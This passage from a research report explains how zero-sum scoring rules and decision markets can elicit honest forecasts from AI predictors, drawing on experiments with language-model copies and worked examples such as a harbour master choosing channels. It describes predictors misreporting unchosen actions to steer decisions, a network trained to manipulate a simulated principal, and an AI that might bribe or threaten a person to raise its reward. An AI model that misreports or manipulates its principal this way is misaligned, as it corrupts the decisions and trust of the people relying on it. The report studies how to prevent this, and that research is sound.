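where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are their scores. The organiser may have to pay when the participant with the larger wager also has the better score. Luo and colleagues prove that the loss on any question has a limit that doesn't depend on the number of participants or the size of their wagers. For the Brier score with $c=0.5$, it is 0.5.

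By the no-trade argument, an organiser can't get rational participants with a common prior to wager without expecting to pay for it.

Luo and colleagues tested the mechanism on language models, but they did not test whether the models would report honestly. They took each model's probabilities directly from its output and trained only a small added network, which set the wager from the model's internal state.

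In one experiment, several copies of a medical model called Aloe answered questions about biomedical research. For each question, one randomly chosen copy received the abstract of a relevant paper. A copy was right 87.6% of the time with the abstract and 63.1% without it. With four copies, a plain average of their forecasts was right 71.7% of the time, and an average weighted by their WALLA wagers was right 87.0% of the time. With eight copies, the plain average was right 67.2% of the time and the weighted average 87.1%. The copies without the abstract learned to wager almost nothing, so the principal got nearly all the benefit of the abstract without knowing which copy had it.

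A second experiment used artificial forecasting questions on which the private evidence often made the right forecast less certain. A principal that trusts the most confident model will then tend to follow one without the evidence. This table shows how far the combined forecast was from the correct probabilities, measured by total variation distance on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Copies, one with the evidence | Plain average | Weighted by confidence | Weighted by WALLA wagers |
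|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 44.0 | 8.7 |
| 8 | 38.9 | 44.6 | 16.0 |
| 12 | 40.8 | 44.6 | 24.0 |

The copy with the evidence scored 10.3 by itself. WALLA did slightly better than that in the group of four and much worse in the group of twelve. The copy with the best forecast always made the largest wager, but in the group of twelve the small wagers of the eleven uninformed copies added up.

The wagers also reflected whether the evidence was relevant. In a test with four different models, one received the right abstract and another an unrelated one. The unrelated abstract lowered WALLA's accuracy from 82.1% to 81.2%. It lowered the accuracy of a method that gave more weight to models that assigned higher probability to their input text from 83.6% to 77.0%.

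These experiments mostly required the principal to find the one informed model, which is easier than combining several pieces of evidence. WALLA's forecast is a weighted average, so the principal would need another method, such as multiplying odds, to combine independent evidence. It could still use the wagers to decide which model to believe.

Some of the models also wagered when they should have stayed out. On a set of medical exam questions, two of the four models together lost more than the other two won, so the organiser made a profit. Overconfidence was part of the cause. When Luo and colleagues corrected the confidence of Gemma 2, one of the losing models, its losses fell by about half. They had also chosen a training method that is slow to push wagers down to zero, which encouraged models to keep taking part.

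### How much do similar models have to tell each other?

Copies of one model have little information that the others lack unless they receive different evidence. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, ran markets with ten copies of the small model Llama 3.1 8B. Each question came from a test of common misconceptions and offered one right and one wrong answer. The copies had no private signals, and a fixed rule turned their stated confidence into bets. The markets used a subsidised market scoring rule, so they weren't zero-sum either.

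The copies tended to get the same questions wrong, with an average correlation of 0.70 between their errors. If every pair among $N$ forecasters has an error correlation of $\rho$, together they are worth about

$$\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent forecasters. For ten copies this comes to 1.4, and even an unlimited number would be worth no more than $1/\rho$, again about 1.4. The market of ten was right 67.6% of the time and a single copy 70.2%, a difference within the margin of error. Between models from different families the correlation was 0.40, which makes ten forecasters worth about 2.2.

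Much of the similarity comes from training models to give the kinds of answers raters prefer. In the Tulu 3 family, this step raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter model. Telling ten copies of Llama to play different roles, such as a sceptic or a field expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. Begin and colleagues acknowledge that questions about common misconceptions may exaggerate the correlation, and they tested no model larger than 70 billion parameters.

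A principal therefore shouldn't treat agreement between copies as independent confirmation. Having copies with different evidence matters more than having more copies. In the experiment with medical abstracts, identical copies of Aloe differed by 24 percentage points in accuracy because one had read something the others hadn't.

Similarity between predictors makes a zero-sum contest less noisy but hides the mistakes they share. If two predictors' scores each have variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $\rho$, the difference between them has variance $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$. A correlation of 0.70 therefore cuts the variance by 70% compared with independent predictors, which makes it easier to see which one has better evidence. But if all the predictors make the same mistake, they all score zero, just as they would if they were all right, so the principal would have to check their ordinary scores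 to notice.

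## What changes when the predictions decide what is done?

When a principal uses predictions to choose between actions, it can check only the prediction about the action it takes. A predictor can therefore lie about the other actions without penalty, and the lie may lead the principal to choose an action that suits the predictor. Zero-sum scoring removes the motive to do this if all the predictors know the same things. The motive returns when they have private information, because a predictor gains whenever the principal takes an action that its rivals understand less well than it does.

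### One predictor and two actions

*Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (Othman and Sandholm, 2010) shows how a lone predictor can mislead a principal. In its example, one action succeeds 50% of the time and another 25%. The principal asks for both probabilities and takes the action with the higher one. Under the log score, an honest predictor leads the principal to take the first action and expects a score of −1 bit. If the predictor instead claims that the first action succeeds only 20% of the time, the principal takes the second action, and the predictor expects −0.81 bits. The lie halves the principal's chance of success and goes undetected because the principal never tries the first action.

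The predictor gains because an event with a 25% chance is easier to predict than a coin toss. Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule solves this problem for a principal that relies on one predictor and always takes the action that looks best. Symmetric rules, such as the Brier and log scores, treat all outcomes alike, so they don't reward the predictor for outcomes that the principal prefers.

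The intensive care unit in Hudson's example has the same problem if it asks for one prediction with extra care and one without. Because the care cuts the chance of dying from 90% to 20%, an honest predictor expects a Brier score of 0.84 if the unit gives the care and 0.91 if it doesn't. The predictor therefore does best by honestly predicting a 90% chance of death without the care and falsely claiming that the care would make death even more likely.

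### Two predictors that know the same things

Hudson proved that competition can overcome this result. In Hudson's setup, at least two predictors report a probability of success for every action. Under an optimistic decision rule, the principal believes the most favourable prediction about each action and takes the action that looks best. It then gives each predictor a zero-sum score for its prediction about that action. If all the predictors know the true probabilities, honest reporting is an equilibrium, and in every equilibrium the principal takes the best action and every predictor is honest about it.

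The proof is easiest to follow with two predictors.

1. A predictor that is honest about every action never expects a negative score, whichever action the principal takes. In equilibrium neither predictor can therefore expect less than zero, and since the scores cancel, both expect exactly zero.
2. Suppose the principal takes an inferior action because somebody has overstated it. The predictor with the less favourable report can tell the truth about that action without changing the decision, because the principal still believes the other report. The truthful predictor would then expect a positive score, which contradicts the first step.
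3. Suppose the principal passes over the best action because both predictors have understated it. Either one could report the true probability, and the principal would then take the action. The truthful predictor would again expect a positive score.

In Othman and Sandholm's example, suppose both predictors claim 20% for the first action. If one switches to the true 50%, the principal takes that action. The predictor that switched then expects a score of −1 bit and its rival −1.32, so telling the truth gains it 0.32 bits. The first action is harder to predict, but neither predictor has a reason to avoid it, because the extra uncertainty lowers both scores equally.

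The theorem is weaker for actions that the principal doesn't take, but it still limits how far predictors can lie about them. Suppose both predictors know that action X succeeds 50% of the time and action Z 45% of the time. If predictor 2 claims that Z succeeds only 20% of the time, predictor 1 can claim 51%. The principal then takes Z, and predictor 1 wins by 0.059 under the Brier score because its claim is much closer to the truth. To avoid losing this way, a predictor has to report a probability for Z within about five percentage points of 45%. The threat of predictor 1's overstatement therefore discourages predictor 2 from lying.

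The principal doesn't have to be optimistic. Hudson shows that if it maximises expected utility and there are two predictors, it can average their reports. With three or more, all of them might understate the value of the best action so heavily that no single predictor could correct the average. The principal can avoid this by picking one predictor at random and taking the action that predictor rates highest. Another rule, taking an action on which the predictors disagree, makes them honest about every action. But this rule fails if their reports contain even slight errors, and predictors with private signals would disagree all the time.

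Changing the scoring rule is less promising, because Hudson proves that among symmetric rules, only zero-sum ones can provide this guarantee. The principal must also describe its actions in enough detail. A diner who asks only which restaurant to choose leaves the predictors free to influence what the diner orders there. More detail makes the list of actions longer, but the principal can search it by repeatedly asking which half contains the better choice. With 1,024 actions, this takes ten comparisons.

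### Private information about one action

The proof assumes that every predictor can check every other. An example original to this report shows what can happen otherwise. A harbour master can send a ship through channel X or channel Z and wants it to dock on time. Both predictors know that X succeeds 50% of the time. Z succeeds either 45% of the time or never, depending on whether a sandbank has shifted, and the two cases are equally likely. Only predictor 1 has seen a survey of the sandbank. The predictors send sealed reports under a zero-sum Brier score, and the harbour master follows the optimistic rule.

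Predictor 2's honest belief about Z is 22.5%. If the survey is good and predictor 1 honestly reports 45%, the harbour master chooses X, and both predictors score zero. If predictor 1 says 51% instead, the harbour master chooses Z. Predictor 1's report is off by 6 percentage points and predictor 2's by 22.5, so predictor 1 gains

$$0.225^2-0.06^2\approx 0.047.$$

The ship's chance of docking on time falls from 50% to 45%. When both predictors knew the truth, the overstatement deterred lying. Now it penalizes an honest predictor for knowing less.

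Predictor 2 can protect itself by considering why the harbour master would choose Z. That would happen only if predictor 1 overstated Z's chance of success, and predictor 1 gains from doing so only if the survey is good. If Z were chosen, that would therefore imply a 45% chance of success, so predictor 2 should report 45%. The table shows predictor 1's expected score from claiming 51%, compared with zero in every case for an honest report.

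| Predictor 2's report about Z | Survey is good | Survey is bad |
|---|---|---|
| 22.5% | +0.047 | −0.209 |
| 45% | −0.004 | −0.058 |

Once predictor 2 reports 45%, predictor 1 no longer gains from lying, and the harbour master always chooses X. Predictor 2 is reasoning like someone who turns down a bet because the other side is keen to make it. Predictors don't need to reason this way when they are scored on sealed, compulsory reports about a fixed event. Here, though, the harbour master compares the reports about Z only after choosing Z, so predictor 2 has to consider what that choice would reveal.

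The no-trade reasoning protects the harbour master in this example, but predictor 2 no longer reports its plain belief. The protection may also be hard to learn, because no score depends on predictor 2's report on Z while the harbour master keeps choosing X. That report could drift during training, and once it fell below 40%, predictor 1 could again gain by overstating Z.

### Private information on both sides

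The same reasoning doesn't always protect the principal. Suppose everyone knows that X succeeds 60% of the time, and the prior probability that Z would succeed is 50%. Each predictor has a signal about whether Z would succeed. Each signal is right 80% of the time, and the signals' errors are independent.

| Signals about Z | Share of cases | Z's chance of success | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
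| Both "yes" | 34% | 94% | Z |
| One of each | 32% | 50% | X |
| Both "no" | 34% | 6% | X |

If the predictors report honestly, the optimistic rule fails whenever their signals conflict, because it discards half the evidence. The principal hears 80% and 20%, believes the 80% and takes Z, although X is better. The rule was harmless when all the predictors knew the truth.

Honesty isn't a best response either. If a predictor has seen "no", the principal will take Z only if the rival has seen "yes", in which case Z's chance is 50%. The predictor gains 0.09 in those cases by reporting 50% instead of 20%. The 50% report is accurate in those cases, but the principal still follows the rival's 80% and takes the wrong action.

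A principal that multiplies the odds would choose correctly if both predictors were honest. But a predictor that has seen "no" can gain by reporting the prior of 50% while its rival reports honestly. If the rival has seen "yes", the principal calculates 80% instead of 50% and takes Z. The rival's report is then off by 30 percentage points and the first predictor's is right, so the first predictor again gains 0.09. If the rival has also seen "no", the principal takes X and both score zero. Hiding a "no" therefore gains a predictor about 0.03 on average. Sealing the reports prevented this when the event was fixed, but when the principal acts on the reports, a predictor can gain by hiding what it has seen even if no rival sees its report.

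Hudson spent much of a research project looking for a scoring rule and a decision rule that would get privately informed predictors to report honestly in a single round, and came to doubt that they exist. The obstacle, as in these examples, is that a predictor does best by reporting what it would believe about an action if it learned that the principal had taken it, and the principal's choice reveals something about the other reports.

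### Would repeated predictions help?

Hudson conjectures that repeating the predictions could succeed where a single round fails. If predictors share a common prior and receive private signals, some combination of a scoring rule and a decision rule should make their repeated public predictions converge to the probabilities that their combined information supports. Hudson hasn't proved this, and notes that a predictor might lie early on to lead its rivals into larger mistakes later.

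Even honest predictors would sometimes fail to converge to the right answer. If an action succeeds only when two coins match and each predictor sees only one, both can keep predicting 50% forever. The conjecture therefore needs a restriction like separability, or a way for predictors to communicate more than their current probabilities. Ostrovsky's theorem, the closest known result, applies to a market with a subsidy or noise traders and to an event that the forecasts can't affect. A zero-sum contest that guides a decision has no subsidy or noise traders, and its forecasts can affect the event.

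Hudson's experiments offer indirect evidence about predictors that disagree. In a simulated environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, a neural network learned to predict what would follow from each action, and an artificial principal usually took the actions that looked best. Training deliberately rewarded the network for influencing the choice. When the network trained on its own score alone, it became very accurate about the chosen actions, but its accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the principal's results stopped improving. Under zero-sum training, both accuracy across all actions and the principal's results kept improving.

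One version of the zero-sum training got two different predictions from the same model by using dropout, which switches off random parts of a network. In a second experiment, this version removed manipulation that a model had already learned, faster and more thoroughly than training in which the model could not influence the choice. Hudson treats this result as evidence about predictors with different information.

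It is weak evidence about private signals, however, because dropout gives each copy random errors and neither copy can tell on which actions it has the advantage. Predictor 1 in the channel example knows exactly where it has the advantage. Hudson suggests that dropout may have helped because the more accurate copy gained from having the principal take the action in question. Predictor 1 wants the harbour master to choose Z for the same reason. This incentive can help a principal explore neglected actions, but it can also lead the principal to choose a worse one.

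### Giving copies of one model the same evidence

The simplest way to meet the theorem's conditions is to score two copies of one model against each other and give both the same evidence, so that neither knows more than the other about any action. A developer can do this if it holds all the weather data, engine logs and surveys. If the evidence belongs to competing firms that won't share it, private information is a problem again.

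Each copy must also treat the other's report as fixed. A copy that assumes the other will always match its report expects a score of zero whether it reports truthfully or not, so the scoring gives it no incentive to be accurate. Hudson describes this requirement as following causal decision theory, under which an agent considers only what its own choice causes. How to train a model to reason this way reliably is an open problem.

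Separately trained models of similar ability might come close to having the same beliefs, but a lasting blind spot in one would still let the other gain by steering outcomes. Hudson gives the example of two systems that predict how viewers will rate films. If one always predicts a rating of zero for *Pulp Fiction*, the other gains whenever it can steer a viewer towards that film. Training should gradually correct such a blind spot, but Hudson regards similar ability as a stopgap and doesn't expect it to be enough for very powerful models.

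### Sometimes taking the worse action

A principal can also give every action some chance of being taken, so that every prediction might be tested. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, works out how to score predictions in that case. In its example, a manager will hire one of two developers. A market currently gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B 80%. An expert agrees about B but believes that A's chance is 70%. If the manager always hires the developer who looks better, B gets the job and the expert earns nothing for correcting the market about A. The expert does better by pretending that B is incompetent, so that the manager hires A.

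Their solution is to choose at random and divide the score by the probability of the action taken. If $d_a$ is the probability of taking action $a$ and $p_a$ is the prediction about it, the expected score is

$$\sum_a d_a\cdot\frac{1}{d_a}\,E[s(p_a,x)\mid a]=\sum_a E[s(p_a,x)\mid a].$$

The probabilities cancel, so the expert gains nothing by changing them. Rare actions carry large scores, which exactly make up for their rarity.

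The same division works for sealed zero-sum scores. Each predictor then in effect faces a separate contest on every action, and its best report in each is its plain posterior, whatever its rivals know. In the channel example, suppose that 1% of the time the harbour master takes the channel that looks worse. If the survey is good, predictor 1 expects a score of 0.051 from honestly reporting 45% for Z and 0.047 from claiming 51%. Predictor 2 can safely report 22.5%. The randomisation lowers the ship's chance of docking on time by about 0.3 percentage points on average, compared with 2.5 points when predictor 1 exploits an honest rival.

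Chen and colleagues also prove that the principal must give every action some chance of being taken. If an action has no chance, two experts who disagree only about that action expect the same score from any given report, so the scoring rule can't give each of them a strict reason to report their own belief.

This requirement is the method's main weakness. A harbour master who would never send a ship onto the rocks can't credibly promise to do so one time in a hundred. Making the chance smaller doesn't remove the problem, and it makes the scores more erratic, since the score for an action taken with a 1% chance is multiplied by 100. In the subsidised market that Chen and colleagues study, the principal's largest possible loss grows without limit as the chance shrinks. Hudson adds that very small chances require very large amounts of training data, and that people often don't know exactly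 how likely they are to take each action.

Hudson shows that if predictors are equally well informed, the principal can randomise only among actions it finds acceptable. If they have private information, a predictor could still gain by getting an action onto the list of acceptable ones. Randomising among all actions therefore best suits simulations and low-stakes choices. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) uses this approach in simulated markets to train agents that hold different information. The agents receive clues about each situation, report probabilities for each action, and learn from their scores.

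### One predictor recommends and another forecasts

Caspar Oesterheld, who studies scoring rules for decisions, proposed splitting the work between two predictors. One recommends an action and receives a reward in proportion to how well things turn out for the principal. The other forecasts the result of that action and receives an ordinary proper score. The recommender earns the most by recommending the best action and the forecaster by forecasting accurately, so honesty is the best strategy for both, even if they have different information.

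If success is easy to define, a single predictor can do both jobs. Suppose the principal takes the action with the highest reported chance of success, $q$, and pays $2q-q^2$ if it succeeds and $-q^2$ if it fails. When the true chance is $p$, the predictor expects

$$p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

A predictor does best by being honest about the action the principal takes, and its expected score is highest when that action has the highest possible $p$. In Othman and Sandholm's example, the first action is now worth 0.25 to the predictor and the second only 0.06. Their impossibility result doesn't apply to this rule, which is asymmetric because it rewards success.

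Neither version combines private information by itself, because the recommender uses only its own evidence. The forecaster could see the recommender's estimate and improve on it, but only after the recommender has made its choice. If the forecaster reported first, it might mislead the recommender into choosing an action that is easy to predict. The next table compares the designs in the example with two 80% signals, where X succeeds 60% of the time.

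| Design | Average chance of success |
|---|---|
| Always take X | 60.0% |
| Optimistic rule, honest reports | 68.4% |
| Principal multiplies the odds, predictors hide bad news | 68.4% |
| One predictor recommends | 70.0% |
| Principal multiplies the odds, takes the worse-looking action 1% of the time | 71.3% |
| Both signals pooled | 71.6% |

Oesterheld and Hudson disagree about how much the principal has to know about its own preferences. Hudson objects that rewarding a predictor for good results requires specifying which results are good, which is often hard. An outcome could also change what the principal wants or whether it can report honestly. An AI system rewarded according to a person's stated satisfaction might try to bribe or threaten that person. Oesterheld replies that the principal only has to judge the outcome that happens. In Hudson's design, it has to compare probability distributions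 over possible outcomes, which may be so large and complicated that a predictor could exploit the principal's mistakes.

Both objections have merit, and which matters more depends on the question. If the goal is for a ship to dock by Friday, anyone can check whether it did, so rewarding a recommender for success would be straightforward and would avoid the problem of steering. When a decision has many kinds of consequences, the principal would have to put a value on all of them. A recommender would then have a reason to bring about whatever the principal rewards, and some researchers want to restrict AI systems to prediction to avoid giving them such a reason.

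### Subsidies make some actions more profitable

Oesterheld also pointed out that a subsidy can undo Hudson's result even when all predictors know the same things. Suppose the principal pays each predictor for improving on a baseline forecast. Both predictors know that X succeeds 50% of the time and Z 45%. The baseline is right about X but gives Z only 20%. If the principal takes X, there is nothing to improve and both predictors earn zero. If one or both claim 51% for Z, the principal takes Z, and a predictor that made the claim earns

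$$0.25^2-0.06^2\approx 0.059.$$

An overoptimistic baseline causes a similar problem. If it assigns 60% to Z, the predictors have an incentive not to correct it fully, because the principal would then choose X and give them no reward.

A deliberately weak predictor has the same effect as a baseline. If it predicts 50% for every action, its informed rivals gain most when the principal takes an action whose outcome probability is far from 50%. A flat payment doesn't have this drawback as long as it is the same for every action and outcome.

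### When information creates something to share

The no-trade theorems assume that the value of what people trade doesn't depend on what they learn from the trade. Bond and Eraslan (2006) show in *Information-based trade* that trade can occur without noise traders when an asset's value depends on what its owner does with it. For example, the owner of a controlling stake in a company may have to decide whether to restructure the company or sell off its divisions.

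In their example, an asset is worth 2 if conditions are type α and the owner takes action A, 1 if conditions are type β and the owner takes action B, and nothing otherwise. The two types are equally likely, and the seller and the buyer each have a signal that is right 75% of the time. The buyer offers 0.80 regardless of its signal.

- If the seller's signal points to α, keeping the asset and taking A is worth 1.50 on average, so the seller refuses.
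- If the seller's signal points to β, keeping the asset and taking B is worth only 0.75, so the seller accepts.

The buyer learns from the acceptance that the seller's signal pointed to β. If the buyer's own signal points to α, the two types are equally likely, and taking A is worth 1.00. If both signals point to β, the asset has a 90% chance of being type β, and taking B is worth 0.90. Either way the asset is worth more than the buyer paid, so both sides gain even though each understands why the other agreed. Trade raises the asset's average value from 1.125 to about 1.22, as much as pooling both signals would.

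Better information may lead the harbour master to a better channel, but predictors in a zero-sum contest get no share of that gain, because their scores still add up to zero. Rewarding a recommender in proportion to success does give it a share, much as the buyer benefits from using the asset well.

Competition might also help when AI systems care directly about what the principal does. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) studies a person who consults several AI systems whose aims all differ somewhat from the person's own. It assumes that some weighted average of the systems' aims comes close to the person's. For example, several medical systems might all want to help patients, but each might also favour a different company's drugs. If every company has a system, these biases cancel out on average.

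Suppose one perfectly aligned system could tell the person enough to choose the best action. Collina and colleagues prove that the person does nearly as well in every equilibrium among misaligned systems, provided that some weighted average of the systems' aims is close to the person's. Any one of the systems could switch to being fully helpful, and the result would be the same whichever one switched. In equilibrium no system gains by switching, so the switch can't serve the weighted average of their aims any better either. Because that average is close to the person's aims, the person can't be doing much worse than with the aligned system. If the two match to within $\varepsilon$, the shortfall is at most $2\varepsilon$.

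They obtain a similar guarantee when the person tries all the systems and then relies only on the most helpful one. Another of their theorems covers a person who simply states honest beliefs during the conversation. It requires, among other conditions, that the person's information and the systems' information be substitutes.

These results don't carry over to zero-sum scoring, because a system whose only objective is relative accuracy has no separate goal for what the person does. The results also assume that all the AI systems see the same evidence, so any one of them could disclose everything the others know. The proof relies on the threat that one of them might do so. When each system has its own private signal, no single system can reveal the whole answer, so the proof no longer guarantees that the person will learn it.
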